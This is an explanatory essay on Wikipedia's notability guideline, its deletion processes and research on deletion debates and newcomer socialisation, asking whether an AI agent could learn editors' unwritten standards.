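# Can AI agents learn Wikipedia's unwritten standards for what deserves an article?

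## Notability and how Wikipedia decides what to delete

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia written by volunteers, who also decide which subjects get their own article. Their test is notability, which depends mainly on whether reliable, independent sources have covered a subject in some depth. The question is whether an AI system could learn to apply that test as the volunteers do.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task with little step-by-step direction, taking actions such as searching, editing and replying. Here, the agent receives a draft article and must judge whether experienced editors would keep it. Suppose the draft describes a small software company and cites three sources: a New York Times article about a different company, which mentions this one in a single sentence; a long profile on a Forbes blog; and a favourable review on a personal technology blog. An experienced editor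 would consider none of these sources usable, even though the draft reads well and its footnotes look respectable.

### Who decides, and under what rules

The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, operates Wikipedia and reserves certain legal rights. Otherwise, editors govern themselves under Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines. The community gives some editors, called administrators, extra technical powers, chiefly to delete pages, view deleted pages and block accounts. In a contested case, an administrator is supposed to carry out what other editors have agreed, regardless of the administrator's own opinion of the subject.

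The editors also write the rules, which differ in force. A policy is a widely accepted standard that everyone should normally follow. A guideline is a best practice supported by consensus, which editors should apply with common sense and occasional exceptions. An essay is advice from one or more editors, and nobody needs approval to write one. If a guideline seems to conflict with a policy, editors may follow the policy until someone revises the pages to agree.

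People cite all of these by shortcut in arguments, such as WP:NOR for the policy against original research. The shortcuts look alike, so a newcomer cannot tell from one whether the page it links to has the whole community's support or only its author's.

### The notability guideline

Notability is a guideline that editors introduced as a general proposal in September 2006, having already used versions of it for particular subject areas. Worries about biographies of living people then led Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, to add to the policy What Wikipedia Is Not. He wrote that Wikipedia was not a newspaper and that editors should try to judge a subject's long-term historical standing. Wales was unsure whether the change would survive, but other editors refined and extended it within weeks.

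Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, as it stood in April 2024, editors presume that a topic merits an article if it passes either the general test or the guideline for its subject area, and if the policy What Wikipedia Is Not does not exclude it. To pass the general test, a topic needs "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject". The guideline explains nearly every word of that phrase separately.

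Coverage is significant when it treats the topic directly and in enough detail that a writer can base an article on it without doing original research. The topic need not be the main subject of the source. A book-length history of IBM qualifies as significant coverage of IBM. A newspaper article on Bill Clinton that mentions in passing a high-school jazz band called Three Blind Mice does not count as significant coverage of the band, and neither does the one sentence about the software company in the New York Times.

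A reliable source can be in any medium or language, online or offline, but it must have editorial integrity, meaning that someone other than the author takes responsibility for what it publishes. Self-published blogs generally don't meet this standard, which rules out the technology review. A source is not independent if the subject or its associates produced it, as with press releases, advertisements and autobiographies. Forbes blog profiles are often based on a company's own marketing material or paid for by the company, so editors tend to reject them as neither independent nor reliable.

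The sources should also be secondary, meaning that they discuss or analyse material from elsewhere. There is no fixed number, but editors generally expect more than one. Several pieces by the same author usually count as one source, as does a story reprinted in several newspapers.

The draft fails because a single source has to meet all of these conditions, and none of the three does. The New York Times article is reliable, independent and secondary, but its coverage is trivial. The Forbes profile is detailed but compromised. An agent that scored the citations separately for prestige and for length could easily miss that these strengths belong to different sources.

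Passing the test creates only a presumption that a topic deserves its own article. Editors may still decide that a paragraph in a broader article would serve readers better, as they normally do with translations of books.

Notability is also a property of the subject, not the article. Good writing can't make a topic notable if nobody outside Wikipedia has covered it, and a badly written page with no citations may be about a notable topic. Editors are therefore supposed to look for sources that the article doesn't cite, and to consider that sources may exist even if a search finds none. But once someone has challenged an article, just asserting that sources must exist seldom persuades anyone. An agent that reads only the draft sees at best part of the relevant evidence.

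A topic becomes notable only after the outside world has noticed it, and a brief burst of news may not be enough. Editors generally avoid writing a biography of someone if reliable sources cover them only in connection with a single event and they are otherwise likely to stay out of the public eye. But a topic that has had significant coverage does not need continuing coverage to stay notable.

The guidelines for particular subjects mostly offer shortcuts by listing checkable facts that make adequate sources likely. Some, notably the one for organisations and companies, are stricter than the general test. Those for academics and geographic features work on different principles. *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model* (Mayfield and Black, 2019) describes an editor who cited the geographic guideline and saved an article on a sparsely populated island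 in the Indian state of Kerala from deletion. WikiProjects, which are groups of editors with a common interest, also publish notability advice, but it has only the standing of an essay.

### Deletionists and inclusionists

Editors have never agreed on how strict notability standards should be. Deletionists favour strict standards and inclusionists favour generous ones, though Mayfield and Black rightly treat the two as ends of a spectrum.

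The best argument deletionists make is about upkeep, though they often talk about the dignity of an encyclopedia. Every article needs someone to watch it for vandalism, errors and advertising, and volunteers have limited time. If there are no independent sources, even a diligent editor has nothing to check the text against, so whatever the subject's publicist wrote is likely to stay.

Inclusionists start from the slogan "Wikipedia is not paper". They argue that a new article takes no room from any other, and that nobody can predict which obscure facts readers will want. Articles also tend to start badly and get better, so early deletion throws away somebody's work and the chance to improve it. The most extreme inclusionists would admit any potentially valuable information that someone can independently verify. The journalist Timothy Noah made a related challenge in 2007, while Noah's own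 entry was under threat, by asking why Wikipedia needs a rule on notability if it already has one on verifiability.

Wikipedia's notability guideline requires more than verifiable facts because those facts may be too few, or too one-sided, to make an article. Editors ask for significant coverage so that they can write more than half a paragraph, and for several sources so that the article does not rest on one author's point of view. An inclusionist can accept these reasons and still believe that a short, accurate page does no harm.

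Inclusionists and deletionists can both find support in the same case. In 2007 Wales started an article on Mzoli's, a South African restaurant, and an administrator deleted it 22 minutes later. The press took an interest, many editors worked on the article, and it stayed. Inclusionists could say that the administrator had gone too far, while deletionists could say that the process had worked because the challenge brought out evidence that the restaurant was notable.

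Much of the disagreement is about whether it is worse to lose a good article or keep a bad one, and the guideline has no rule for weighing these mistakes. For some drafts, then, whether experienced editors would keep the article depends on which of them take part in the discussion.

### The routes to deletion

Most pages that administrators delete are never debated. According to Wikipedia's criteria, speedy deletion is for pages with no practical chance of surviving a debate. Anyone can tag such a page, and an administrator can delete it at once if they agree that it fits an item on a fixed list, such as vandalism, copyright violation or pure advertising.

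Since August 2025 the list has also covered some machine-written articles. The original rule let administrators quickly remove an AI-generated article that met certain criteria, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. By August 2026 editors had amended the list to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and had added technical indicators of what counts as unambiguous. Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 reported these changes in *Again and Again* (2026), a column in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost. An LLM, or large language model, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce language.

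Proposed deletion is for articles that fit no speedy criterion but whose deletion seems uncontroversial. An editor tags the article, and an administrator deletes it after seven days unless anyone objects. Separate versions of the process cover biographies of living people that cite no sources and, under Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, pages whose only significant contributor has a history of using AI. Because a page can now be deleted for how somebody wrote it, before anyone considers whether its subject is notable, an agent that judges notability perfectly could still be wrong about whether the page will be deleted.

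Contested and doubtful cases go to Articles for Deletion (AfD), the public forum where editors discuss whether to keep, delete, merge or redirect an article. A redirect sends readers from one title to another page. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) noted in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* that since 24 March 2026 the forum has handled merger proposals that editors used to discuss elsewhere. On the same day, editors opened a debate on renaming the forum "Articles for discussion".

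### One discussion from nomination to appeal

As of June 2026, the instructions on Wikipedia's Articles for deletion page require anyone who doubts a subject's notability to search at least Google, Google Books and Google News before proposing deletion. If the search turns up adequate sources, lack of notability is no longer a reason to delete the article, even if the article cites none of them. Otherwise, the nominator, who needs a registered account, briefly explains what is wrong with the article and what they found in the search.

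Mayfield and Black reproduce part of the deletion discussion for the article "Missed Call". The nominator wrote that it "Seems to fail WP:NOT", that it was essentially social commentary, and that its major assertions had no references. WP:NOT is the shortcut for What Wikipedia Is Not, a policy with many parts. Mayfield and Black take the nominator to mean the part about dictionary entries, though the nomination does not specify which part.

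Discussion then normally runs for at least seven days, though it can end sooner if consensus is already clear. Anyone acting in good faith may join, including the article's authors and people without an account. Participants sign their comments and put their preferred outcome in bold, with a reason. Editors often call these "!votes", using the programmer's sign for "not", because they inform the decision but don't formally bind it. Evidence is supposed to count for far more than the number of people on each side.

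In the deletion discussion for "Missed Call," one editor voted to delete, calling it "Just a junk article, not notable." Another voted to keep it, writing "I added enough links to merit inclusion." This editor argued that missed calls were a problem for business revenue as well as a social matter, and asked the others to look at the article again. Editing an article during its deletion discussion is acceptable. Experienced participants come back to see what has changed, and strike out their earlier vote if the new evidence has changed their minds.

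Under the guideline, both votes are weak arguments. The first voter gives a verdict without reasons. The second reports new links but does not explain whether they are independent of the subject or cover it in any depth, and trouble for businesses is not part of the general test.

At the end, an administrator who took no part in the discussion usually reads it and declares the outcome, though other experienced editors can sometimes do this. The closer looks for rough consensus and may discount votes given without reasons. Votes from "sock puppets", extra accounts that one person runs to look like several people, do not count. The discussion of "Missed Call" drew eight votes and thirteen comments from ten people, and an administrator closed it as Keep.

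If the participants had not reached a rough consensus, the closer could have extended the discussion or closed it as "no consensus", which leaves the article in place. An article can therefore survive AfD even if editors never agree that its subject is notable.

Someone who objects to the result should first discuss it with the closer. The next step is deletion review, a separate forum where editors consider the case for seven days. The grounds listed on Wikipedia's deletion review page include the closer misreading the consensus, a substantial procedural error and a speedy deletion outside the criteria. Disagreeing with the participants is not enough. An editor can instead write a better version of a deleted article, or nominate a surviving one again later. The discussion stays in the archive, where editors may consult it as a non-binding precedent.

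The quoted votes on "Missed Call" don't settle how much sourcing is enough for a page on such an everyday subject, and no written rule (any policy, guideline or essay that editors can link to) gives a figure. Experienced editors still reach verdicts on such pages. A tacit norm is a standard that they share, and that shows in what they accept and reject, but that the written rules state only partly or not at all. Editors eventually write some tacit norms down. According to Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines, a new rule most commonly records what experienced editors already do.

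## What the written rules leave unsaid

Someone who had memorised all of Wikipedia's written rules would still struggle to predict the outcome of the "Missed Call" discussion. The rules don't fully explain how to apply a vague term, which rule takes precedence when two conflict, what editors usually do with a given type of subject, or when citing a rule will help an argument. An agent would have to learn these things some other way.

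### Vague terms and conflicting rules

The notability guideline's examples of "significant" coverage, IBM and the school jazz band, are easy cases. Most disputed pages fall between them. Huq and Ciampaglia (2024) cite the page on Margaret D. Foster, the first female chemist at the United States Geological Survey, who also worked on the Manhattan Project. In 2017 an editor questioned Foster's notability, and the page was flagged for possible deletion.

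Huq and Ciampaglia present this as surprising, given Foster's record. But the general test is based on coverage of a person rather than their career, and the guideline doesn't settle whether an obituary and two pages in a history of the Survey would be enough. A minimum word count wouldn't help much, because editors would argue about which words were about Foster and which were about the laboratory.

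When guidelines conflict, editors don't always do what the text suggests. The written rules let a subject qualify under either the general notability test or a subject guideline, but editors have in effect required some footballers to meet both. An earlier sports guideline presumed that footballers were notable once they had played in a fully professional league, so a substitute who played for ten minutes and was never profiled in a newspaper should have qualified. However, Wikipedia's essay *Articles for deletion/Common outcomes* records a consensus that footballers are not notable if they have played only "a minimal amount" in such a league and "comprehensively fail" the general test.

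A scholar in the humanities or social sciences who fails the guideline for academics sometimes qualifies under the one for authors, especially if they also write for general readers. An agent that inferred from the footballers that the stricter guideline always prevails would reject some scholars whose articles editors keep.

### Habits that editors have written down

The essay on common outcomes mostly lists editors' habits. Editors generally keep articles on legally recognised villages anywhere in the world, however small, as long as a reliable source confirms that the village exists and has that status. They usually keep articles on mayors of regionally important cities, but not on small-town mayors with no other claim to notability. Deletion discussions about news events with a large spike of coverage often end without consensus, so the articles stay. A reader could not predict this from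 the notability guideline, which cautions about brief bursts of news.

The essay offers less help with athletes. Its only specific guidance is that people who compete nationally are more likely to have received significant coverage than those who compete locally; otherwise, the general test applies. Two similar nominations from May 2024 had different outcomes. In Wikipedia's articles for deletion log for 9 May, an editor nominated the article on Agris Elerts for failing both the general test and the guideline for Olympic athletes, adding that its only source was a dead link. In the log for 8 May, the nominator of the article on Paul Boll wrote that Boll "absolutely fails" the skating guideline because he had won no medals at senior level. Editors kept the article on Elerts and deleted the one on Boll. Someone reading only the nominations might well have guessed the reverse, since the case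 against Elerts cited more rules.

Writing down a habit can reinforce it, as happened with schools. *Understanding SCHOOLOUTCOMES*, an essay by the editor Herostratus, quotes the old entry in the list of common outcomes, which said that editors usually kept high schools "except when zero independent sources can be found" to prove that the school existed. This was far more generous than the general test. The entry only described what editors had been doing, but people began to cite it in discussions as a reason to keep the next school. Each school kept this way made the description more accurate.

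In February 2017, editors held a request for comment, an open discussion meant to settle a question of policy, and concluded that secondary schools are not notable merely because they exist. The closing statement, posted on the policy village pump, a Wikipedia forum for debating rules, added the practice of citing the schools entry to the essay on arguments to avoid in deletion discussions. That essay collects reasons that editors often give and that others have generally found unconvincing.

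However, the closers wrote that the discussion "does imply that schools are special", because a similar proposal to presume that all verifiable artists are notable would have failed almost at once. Although the presumption for schools ended, they asked editors not to respond with mass deletion nominations of articles that had benefited from it.

An agent trained mainly on discussions from before 2017 would learn a habit that editors have since rejected. An agent could reasonably use a current list of outcomes to predict that an article about a village will be kept. But it would argue badly if it told other editors that they always keep villages, since the essay containing the list includes "We always keep these articles" among its examples of weak arguments.

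### When citing a rule helps

Mayfield and Black measured how often votes succeeded when editors linked to particular rules in them. They analysed 369,592 discussions from 2005 to 2018 and counted a vote as successful if it matched the closer's declared outcome. Delete votes succeeded 82.0% of the time and Keep votes 64.0%, so a rule cited mostly in Delete votes will look effective even if citing it adds nothing. The fair comparison is between votes that cite the rule and other votes for the same outcome.

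"Ignore all rules" is an official policy that tells editors to disregard any rule that prevents them from improving Wikipedia. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013) reported on a paper that called it a "tension release mechanism". In Mayfield and Black's corpus, Keep votes that cited it succeeded 53.7% of the time, about ten percentage points below Keep votes overall. The success rate of Delete votes that cited it was also lower than usual, by about twelve points.

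An earlier study of 588 discussions by Joyce and colleagues found something different. According to Mayfield and Black's summary, citing the policy was associated with success for Keep votes but not for Delete votes. Differences between the samples may explain much of the conflict. Mayfield and Black found only 1,361 citations of the policy in their whole corpus, and at that rate 588 discussions would contain about two. Joyce and colleagues' result rests on very few votes unless they counted appeals to the policy without a link, which Mayfield and Black's method misses, or drew on years when editors invoked it more often.

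The larger corpus doesn't show that citing "Ignore all rules" harms an argument, either. Editors tend to cite the policy late, on average in the nineteenth contribution to a discussion, and late votes of every kind do worse. By then the participants are probably at odds, and an editor who cites the policy may already have run out of sources to offer.

Votes that cited narrow notability guidelines succeeded much more often. Among Keep votes, the most successful citations were to guidelines on subjects such as astronomical objects, geographic landmarks and local high schools. Specialists had written down criteria that the average participant would not know, and citing them early could decide the outcome. One of the most consistently successful voters in the corpus, who was on the winning side more than 90% of the time, often just cited the relevant guideline in a short early vote, as in a discussion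 about badminton. Delete votes also did very well when they cited the guidelines for regional football leagues and martial arts, which are hard to meet.

The broader a notability rule was, the closer its success rate came to the average for votes that cited any rule. Narrow rules may differ from the average partly because of the subjects they cover. Editors can cite the guideline on astronomical objects only when an article is about one, and such articles may be easy to judge even without the guideline. The result for high schools is also harder to interpret because most of the corpus predates the 2017 decision, so a citation that worked in 2012 may have worked because of the old presumption.

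It is less clear whether citing notability in general predicts success. Joyce and colleagues found that it did for both Keep and Delete votes. Xiao and colleagues found that notability was the most common topic of argument, but that its share of the citations in a discussion was not significantly related to the outcome. Their series of studies began with Xiao and Askin's *What influences online deliberation?* (2014).

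These findings can both be true, because Joyce and colleagues looked at individual votes and Xiao and colleagues looked at whole discussions. Suppose six editors vote to delete an article, four vote to keep it, and all ten cite notability. Notability makes up 100% of the citations, and still would if the numbers were reversed. Its share therefore doesn't help predict which side will win, even if in other discussions a voter who cites notability tends to beat one who cites nothing. A 2026 study of Chinese Wikipedia, *Who Decides What Stays and Why?*, likewise found that notability was the leading rationale whatever the outcome. Mayfield and Black's vote-level results are closer to those of Joyce and colleagues, because votes citing notability rules succeeded more often than votes in general.

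Success rates would be a poor guide for an agent choosing which rule to cite, because a rule can have a high success rate but little influence on the outcome. The Snowball Clause, which lets editors skip the rest of a process when a proposal doesn't have "a snowball's chance in hell" of succeeding, had the highest success rate in the corpus. But people cite it when the result is already obvious, and it had the lowest forecast shift of any rule, meaning that votes citing it barely changed a model's predicted probabilities for the outcome.

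Among Delete votes, the citations that shifted the forecast most were to advice that a trivial mention is not significant coverage and that existing does not make a subject notable. Editors used both to answer a Keep voter who had just claimed that the subject was notable. Whether such a citation helps depends on what the previous person said, which no list of rules could include.

### Why longer rules would not be enough

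Wikipedia's editors keep adding rules. Mayfield and Black list 37 policies, 44 guidelines and 71 essays that people cite in deletion discussions. Several philosophers have given reasons to think that adding more rules would never put all of the standards in writing.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. General terms like "vehicle" have a core of clear cases and a fringe where competent speakers can disagree, a feature of rules that Hart called open texture. Rules for interpreting the rule don't remove the fringe, because they use general terms too. Careful drafting can't remove it either, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. Until the toy car turns up, they have not decided how much they value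 quiet in the park against children's fun.

If Hart is right, a learner with only the text of the rules can decide the core cases, such as rejecting a company whose only coverage is one sentence in the New York Times. For a page like Foster's, the rules may not contain an answer, because editors will settle the question only when they discuss the page. Records of similar decisions would help, but sometimes there may be no right answer to predict until that discussion is over.

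Ludwig Wittgenstein's worry in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) goes further, since it applies even to clear cases. A teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that this continues the series in the same way. The teacher can add an explanation, but the pupil can misunderstand that too, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Wittgenstein concluded that rules still have meaning, but that people follow them through a practice they learn together and correct one another in, rather than by finding the right interpretation.

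A model trained on past deletion decisions resembles Wittgenstein's pupil in some ways. It could match every decision in the archive and then diverge from editors on the next draft. Human newcomers can go wrong in the same way, and a language model has an advantage over the pupil because its training text already reflects how people apply rules in many other cases. Wittgenstein's argument doesn't show that the model must fail, but it does give a reason to keep testing the model on new drafts and correcting it.

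Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Wittgenstein to defend the stronger claim that a model's output counts as correct or incorrect only because people assess it. Fenoglio argues that greater capability would not change this, but leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems some standing of their own. On this view, an agent that had agreed with editors about every school up to January 2017 would have started making mistakes in February, when the standard changed, even though the agent and the schools had stayed the same. But Fenoglio's argument concerns who has the authority to say what is correct, and an agent without that authority could still predict very well what editors will say.

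Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that most people can pick out a friend's face in a large crowd but cannot say how they do it. The police help witnesses describe a face by showing them a collection of noses, mouths and other features and asking them to pick the ones that match. A witness can communicate a good deal about the face this way, but still cannot explain how they recognised the right nose.

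Experienced editors asked to explain what "significant" means would therefore convey only part of what they know. Their decisions might reveal more, and Wikipedia has a very large collection of them. The comparison is imperfect because the witness compares pictures side by side, while an editor usually judges one article at a time. Still, it suggests that a learner with access to editors' decisions can do better than one with only the rules and explanations.

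### Whether a reader can pick up what a group knows

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it needs to be. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divides it into three types. Somatic tacit knowledge, which is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle, has little bearing on Wikipedia, but the other two types matter a good deal.

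Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that someone else needs telling. Collins and Thorne (2026) give the example of the early builders of one type of laser in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Scientists working from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its arrangement, mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept a connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential, though they didn't have to know that. The reason became widely understood and appeared in written accounts only later.

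The schools habit was knowledge of this type. Editors' suspicion of profiles on Forbes blogs is another example, and a newcomer could learn it from one sentence if anyone thought to mention it. A learner limited to text lacks such knowledge only until somebody writes it down.

Collective tacit knowledge is harder to convey. Collins believes that people get it only by taking part in the life of a group. He also believes that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future discovery might change this. In his example of a master baker, a machine can do much of the work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. That standard belongs to the people who bake and eat bread. Deciding how much coverage is enough for an article looks like the same sort of judgement.

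Collins's evidence that language models lack this knowledge comes from physics. For a study published in 2014, he sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. The paper's author was a physics professor, and one respondent called the paper "professionally done". The physicists still chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were incestuous, and the argument resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements largely through conversation in closed groups, which language models can't join.

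Editors judge sources in much the same way, but in public and in writing. Xiao (2016), in *Hidden Gems in the Wikipedia Discussions*, argues that the reasons people give in deletion discussions reveal the community's norms and practices, and could help newcomers learn which kinds of argument others accept. Because these discussions are archived, a model can read the kind of conversation that the physicists had among themselves.

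Part of this reply also comes from Collins (2024), whose *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* holds that in some senses "language contains practice". Someone immersed deeply enough in a group's language can become indistinguishable from a full member, at least in tests where members question them and try to catch them out. Collins and Thorne count emails and texts as conversation, but only between people who already know each other from meeting face to face. Wikipedia is a difficult case for that condition because many of its editors have never met, yet they came to share standards by reading and answering one another's comments.

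Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at the physicists' criteria by chance from written sources alone, but they object that statistics of what people have already written would count against any radical new idea. This objection is serious in physics but less so for Wikipedia, because notability is supposed to depend on what the outside world has already noticed. The narrower danger for Wikipedia is that a model might treat every publication it had rarely seen as unreliable, which would be unfair to subjects covered mainly in small languages or specialist journals.

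Some critics doubt that there is any irreducibly collective knowledge for a model to miss. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, not that a group knows anything beyond what its members know. If so, a model might be able to learn the standards from a sufficiently full record of the interactions. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state explains its behaviour across all the cases the rule covers. A model could then apply a standard for significant coverage without being able to state it, much as an editor does.

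I think the reply to Collins is strong on most of what editors say to one another but weaker on what they leave out. Editors who cast votes like the "junk article" one on "Missed Call" don't explain how they reached their verdict. On Chinese Wikipedia, more than a quarter of deletions contained no explicit rationale. Deletion discussions also don't record the many times an experienced editor looks at a doubtful article and decides not to nominate it.

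Collins and Thorne also insist that learning from a group takes structured exposure, something like an apprenticeship in which general training comes before specialised training. An archive lacks that order. It mixes arguments by novices and veterans, and nobody is there to correct a reader who draws the wrong lesson from one of them.

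## How human newcomers learn the community's judgement

Wikipedia's human newcomers rarely get a structured apprenticeship. Choi, Alexander and colleagues (2010), in *Socialization Tactics in Wikipedia and Their Effects*, searched 12 WikiProjects for the methods companies use to train recruits. They found that members mostly just wrote to newcomers. No project had a curriculum, assigned mentors or gave newcomers a series of tasks that built on one another.

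Socialisation is the process by which newcomers learn and come to follow a community's norms. It must work for some people on Wikipedia, since every veteran was once a newcomer. Understanding how it works would help show what an AI agent, also a newcomer, would need besides the archive.

### From small fixes to a wider role

In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued that people learn a craft by joining the group that practises it. Newcomers start with simple, low-risk work that the group needs, close enough to experienced members to see what the work is for. Lave and Wenger called this legitimate peripheral participation. The apprentice tailors they described began with the finishing touches on a garment, then moved on to sewing, and only later cut the cloth. By then they had handled many finished garments and knew what the cutting had to achieve.

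Apprentices learn less if they can't see the experts at work. Lave and Wenger give the example of apprentice butchers who had little access to the places where experienced butchers did the advanced cutting.

Deciding whether a Wikipedia article should exist is more consequential than correcting a comma. Bryant, Forte and Bruckman (2005), in *Becoming Wikipedian*, used the theory to interpret interviews with nine active editors, five by telephone and four by email. The editors had been contributing for between two months and two and a half years, and all edited daily or almost daily.

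Their first edits were all about things they already knew, such as a favourite band, railways or Wales. One remembered being willing to "fix a comma here and there" but not to restructure an article. Later they began to look after whole sets of articles using a watchlist, which shows recent changes to the articles an editor has chosen to follow. One editor was following 373 pages. Some went on to answer other people's questions or mediate disputes, and one had mostly stopped writing articles in order to do this work.

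Their concerns also shifted from whether a particular article was right to the quality of Wikipedia as a whole. This may matter for notability, because a fan who wants to add an article about a band will naturally ask whether the facts are correct, while somebody who looks after hundreds of pages is more likely to ask who will maintain another one.

Lave and Wenger's tailors knew from the start that there was a group to join, but the Wikipedia editors did not. When describing their first experiences, none of the editors mentioned other users or reading an article's discussion page or edit history before changing it. Unlike the butchers, they could have watched the experts at any time, but they did not know there was anything to watch.

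Bryant and colleagues interviewed nine committed editors, recruited through channels that active members used. They heard nothing from people who had given up, so the interviews can't show how most newcomers fare. The interviews also predate the general notability guideline, so these editors could not have learned their standards by reading it.

### Reading, watching and having work rejected

Few people could start by reading all the rules. Wikipedia already had hundreds of pages on its rules, processes and roles in 2008, as Li, Yao and colleagues (2020) note in *Successful Online Socialization*, and it has become more complicated since. Reading gives a newcomer the vocabulary, but a rule is more informative when an experienced editor links to it in reply to something the newcomer has just done, because the newcomer learns which rule the editor thinks matters in that case.

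Newcomers can learn how much variation other editors tolerate by watching them. Someone who follows deletion discussions about software companies will see which sources the regulars dismiss in a few words and which ones they argue about, while the notability guideline doesn't rank these sources. But nobody corrects the mistakes of newcomers who only watch.

Other editors correct newcomers by reverting, or undoing, their work. A revert shows a newcomer that their own sense of what is acceptable was wrong in that instance, which neither the rules nor other people's discussions can do. Newcomers don't have to ask for this feedback, but it often comes with very little explanation.

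Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012), in *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, classified the first message that each of 6.82 million users received on their talk page, where editors leave one another messages. By 2011, at least 80% of these first messages came from a bot (a program that edits automatically) or from a person using a tool that sends prewritten text. In 2008, 211 people sent more than half of the first messages to that year's new editors, and many of those people were there to fight vandalism. A small group of regulars similarly casts many of the votes in deletion discussions.

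One common message informed the recipient that their edit had been undone because it "appears to be unconstructive". For about two weeks in the autumn of 2011, Geiger and colleagues arranged for the tools to choose at random between three versions of such messages:

- The standard version was impersonal. It told recipients to practise on a test page called the sandbox, to summarise their edits and to read an introduction to editing.
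- The second version gave the same instructions, but the sender gave their username, took responsibility for the revert and invited questions.
- The third version kept the personal introduction and left out the instructions.

The analysis covers only the 2,451 of 4,512 recipients who opened their message within a month. Registered users who got the personal message without instructions were more likely to write to the person who had reverted them than those who got the standard message. There was almost no such effect among people without accounts. The personal message without instructions had no general effect on whether recipients kept editing, though it did better than the standard one among people who had never received a message before.

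The personal message with instructions did worse than the standard one on short-term retention. It also reduced later edits to articles, except among people who had already edited a fair amount. Only 16 people out of 2,445 followed the advice about the sandbox and edited it.

For a newcomer learning notability, the increase in messages to the reverting editor may be more useful than extra edits would have been. A newcomer who writes back can ask why a particular source was not good enough, and the answer will concern their own article. But Geiger and colleagues did not examine what people asked or whether the replies helped. They also note that the third version had an extra line about Wikipedia being written by "people like you and me", so the missing instructions may not explain the result.

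### Advice from experienced editors

Choi and colleagues looked at what happens when veterans themselves write to newcomers. They drew 12 projects at random from the 50 about US states. The 301 newcomers to these projects received 422 messages from existing members around the time they joined. The messages contained invitations, welcomes, requests to do particular tasks, offers of help, praise, constructive criticism and personal remarks.

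Constructive criticism was the only one of these clearly linked to how much newcomers edited overall. It was associated with 10.7% more edits to the project's pages. Newcomers' edits usually fell by 3% to 4% a month, but they fell more slowly among those who had received criticism or a welcome. Offers of help showed a similar but weaker pattern. Edits fell faster among those who had joined after an invitation, perhaps because they had never been very interested.

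In one of the critical messages, a member of the Oregon project warned a newcomer about plagiarism after noticing that much of their material came from one university's special collections. The member then described how they avoid it themselves, by reordering the information and combining several sources. Wikipedia's rules forbid copying, but newcomers also need a practical method for avoiding it, which veterans can teach them.

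Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their data are correlational, so they don't show that criticism makes people edit more. Veterans may write careful criticism only to newcomers who already look promising. The same caution applies to their finding that personal messages were associated with more edits and template messages with fewer, although this fits what Geiger and colleagues found about personal notices and replies.

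Newcomers can also ask experienced volunteers for advice at the Teahouse, a forum whose pilot Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues described in *Tea & Sympathy* (2013). An answer there can cover a case that no rule anticipates, such as whether a review in an obscure trade magazine counts as independent. But newcomers have to know what to ask, and someone who has never heard that editors distrust Forbes blog profiles won't think to ask before citing one.

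A later trial tested whether the Teahouse keeps people on Wikipedia. From October 2014 to January 2015, about 200 new editors a day received an invitation and 50 a day, chosen at random, did not, according to *Teahouse retention analysis*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia staff track their projects. In *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) found that the invited editors stayed at a higher rate in both the short and the long term, whether they had edited a little or a lot.

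Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation. But the experiment measured the effect of being invited to the Teahouse, and Li and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of those invited visited it. Either the visits made a large difference to those few, or the friendly invitation encouraged people who never asked a question, in which case the Teahouse would have kept newcomers without teaching them anything.

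### A tutorial and a class

Volunteers have limited time to answer questions. The Wikipedia Adventure, an interactive tutorial with a space theme, was an attempt to teach newcomers without a volunteer's help. Players earn badges by completing seven missions on skills such as using talk pages, writing neutrally and checking sources.

Narayan and colleagues (2017) surveyed people who had tried an early version of the game *The Wikipedia Adventure*. About 90% of respondents agreed that it had made them more confident as editors and helped them understand Wikipedia better. However, only 42 of the 600 people asked replied, and those who enjoyed the game were probably more likely to do so.

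Narayan and colleagues then ran a trial with 1,967 new accounts. They invited 1,751 of them, chosen at random, to play the tutorial, and 386 completed at least part of it. The other 216 got no invitation. Over the next 180 days, the invitation had no significant effect on how many edits people made, how many of those were to talk pages, or the quality of their work, measured by how well their words survived the next six edits to an article.

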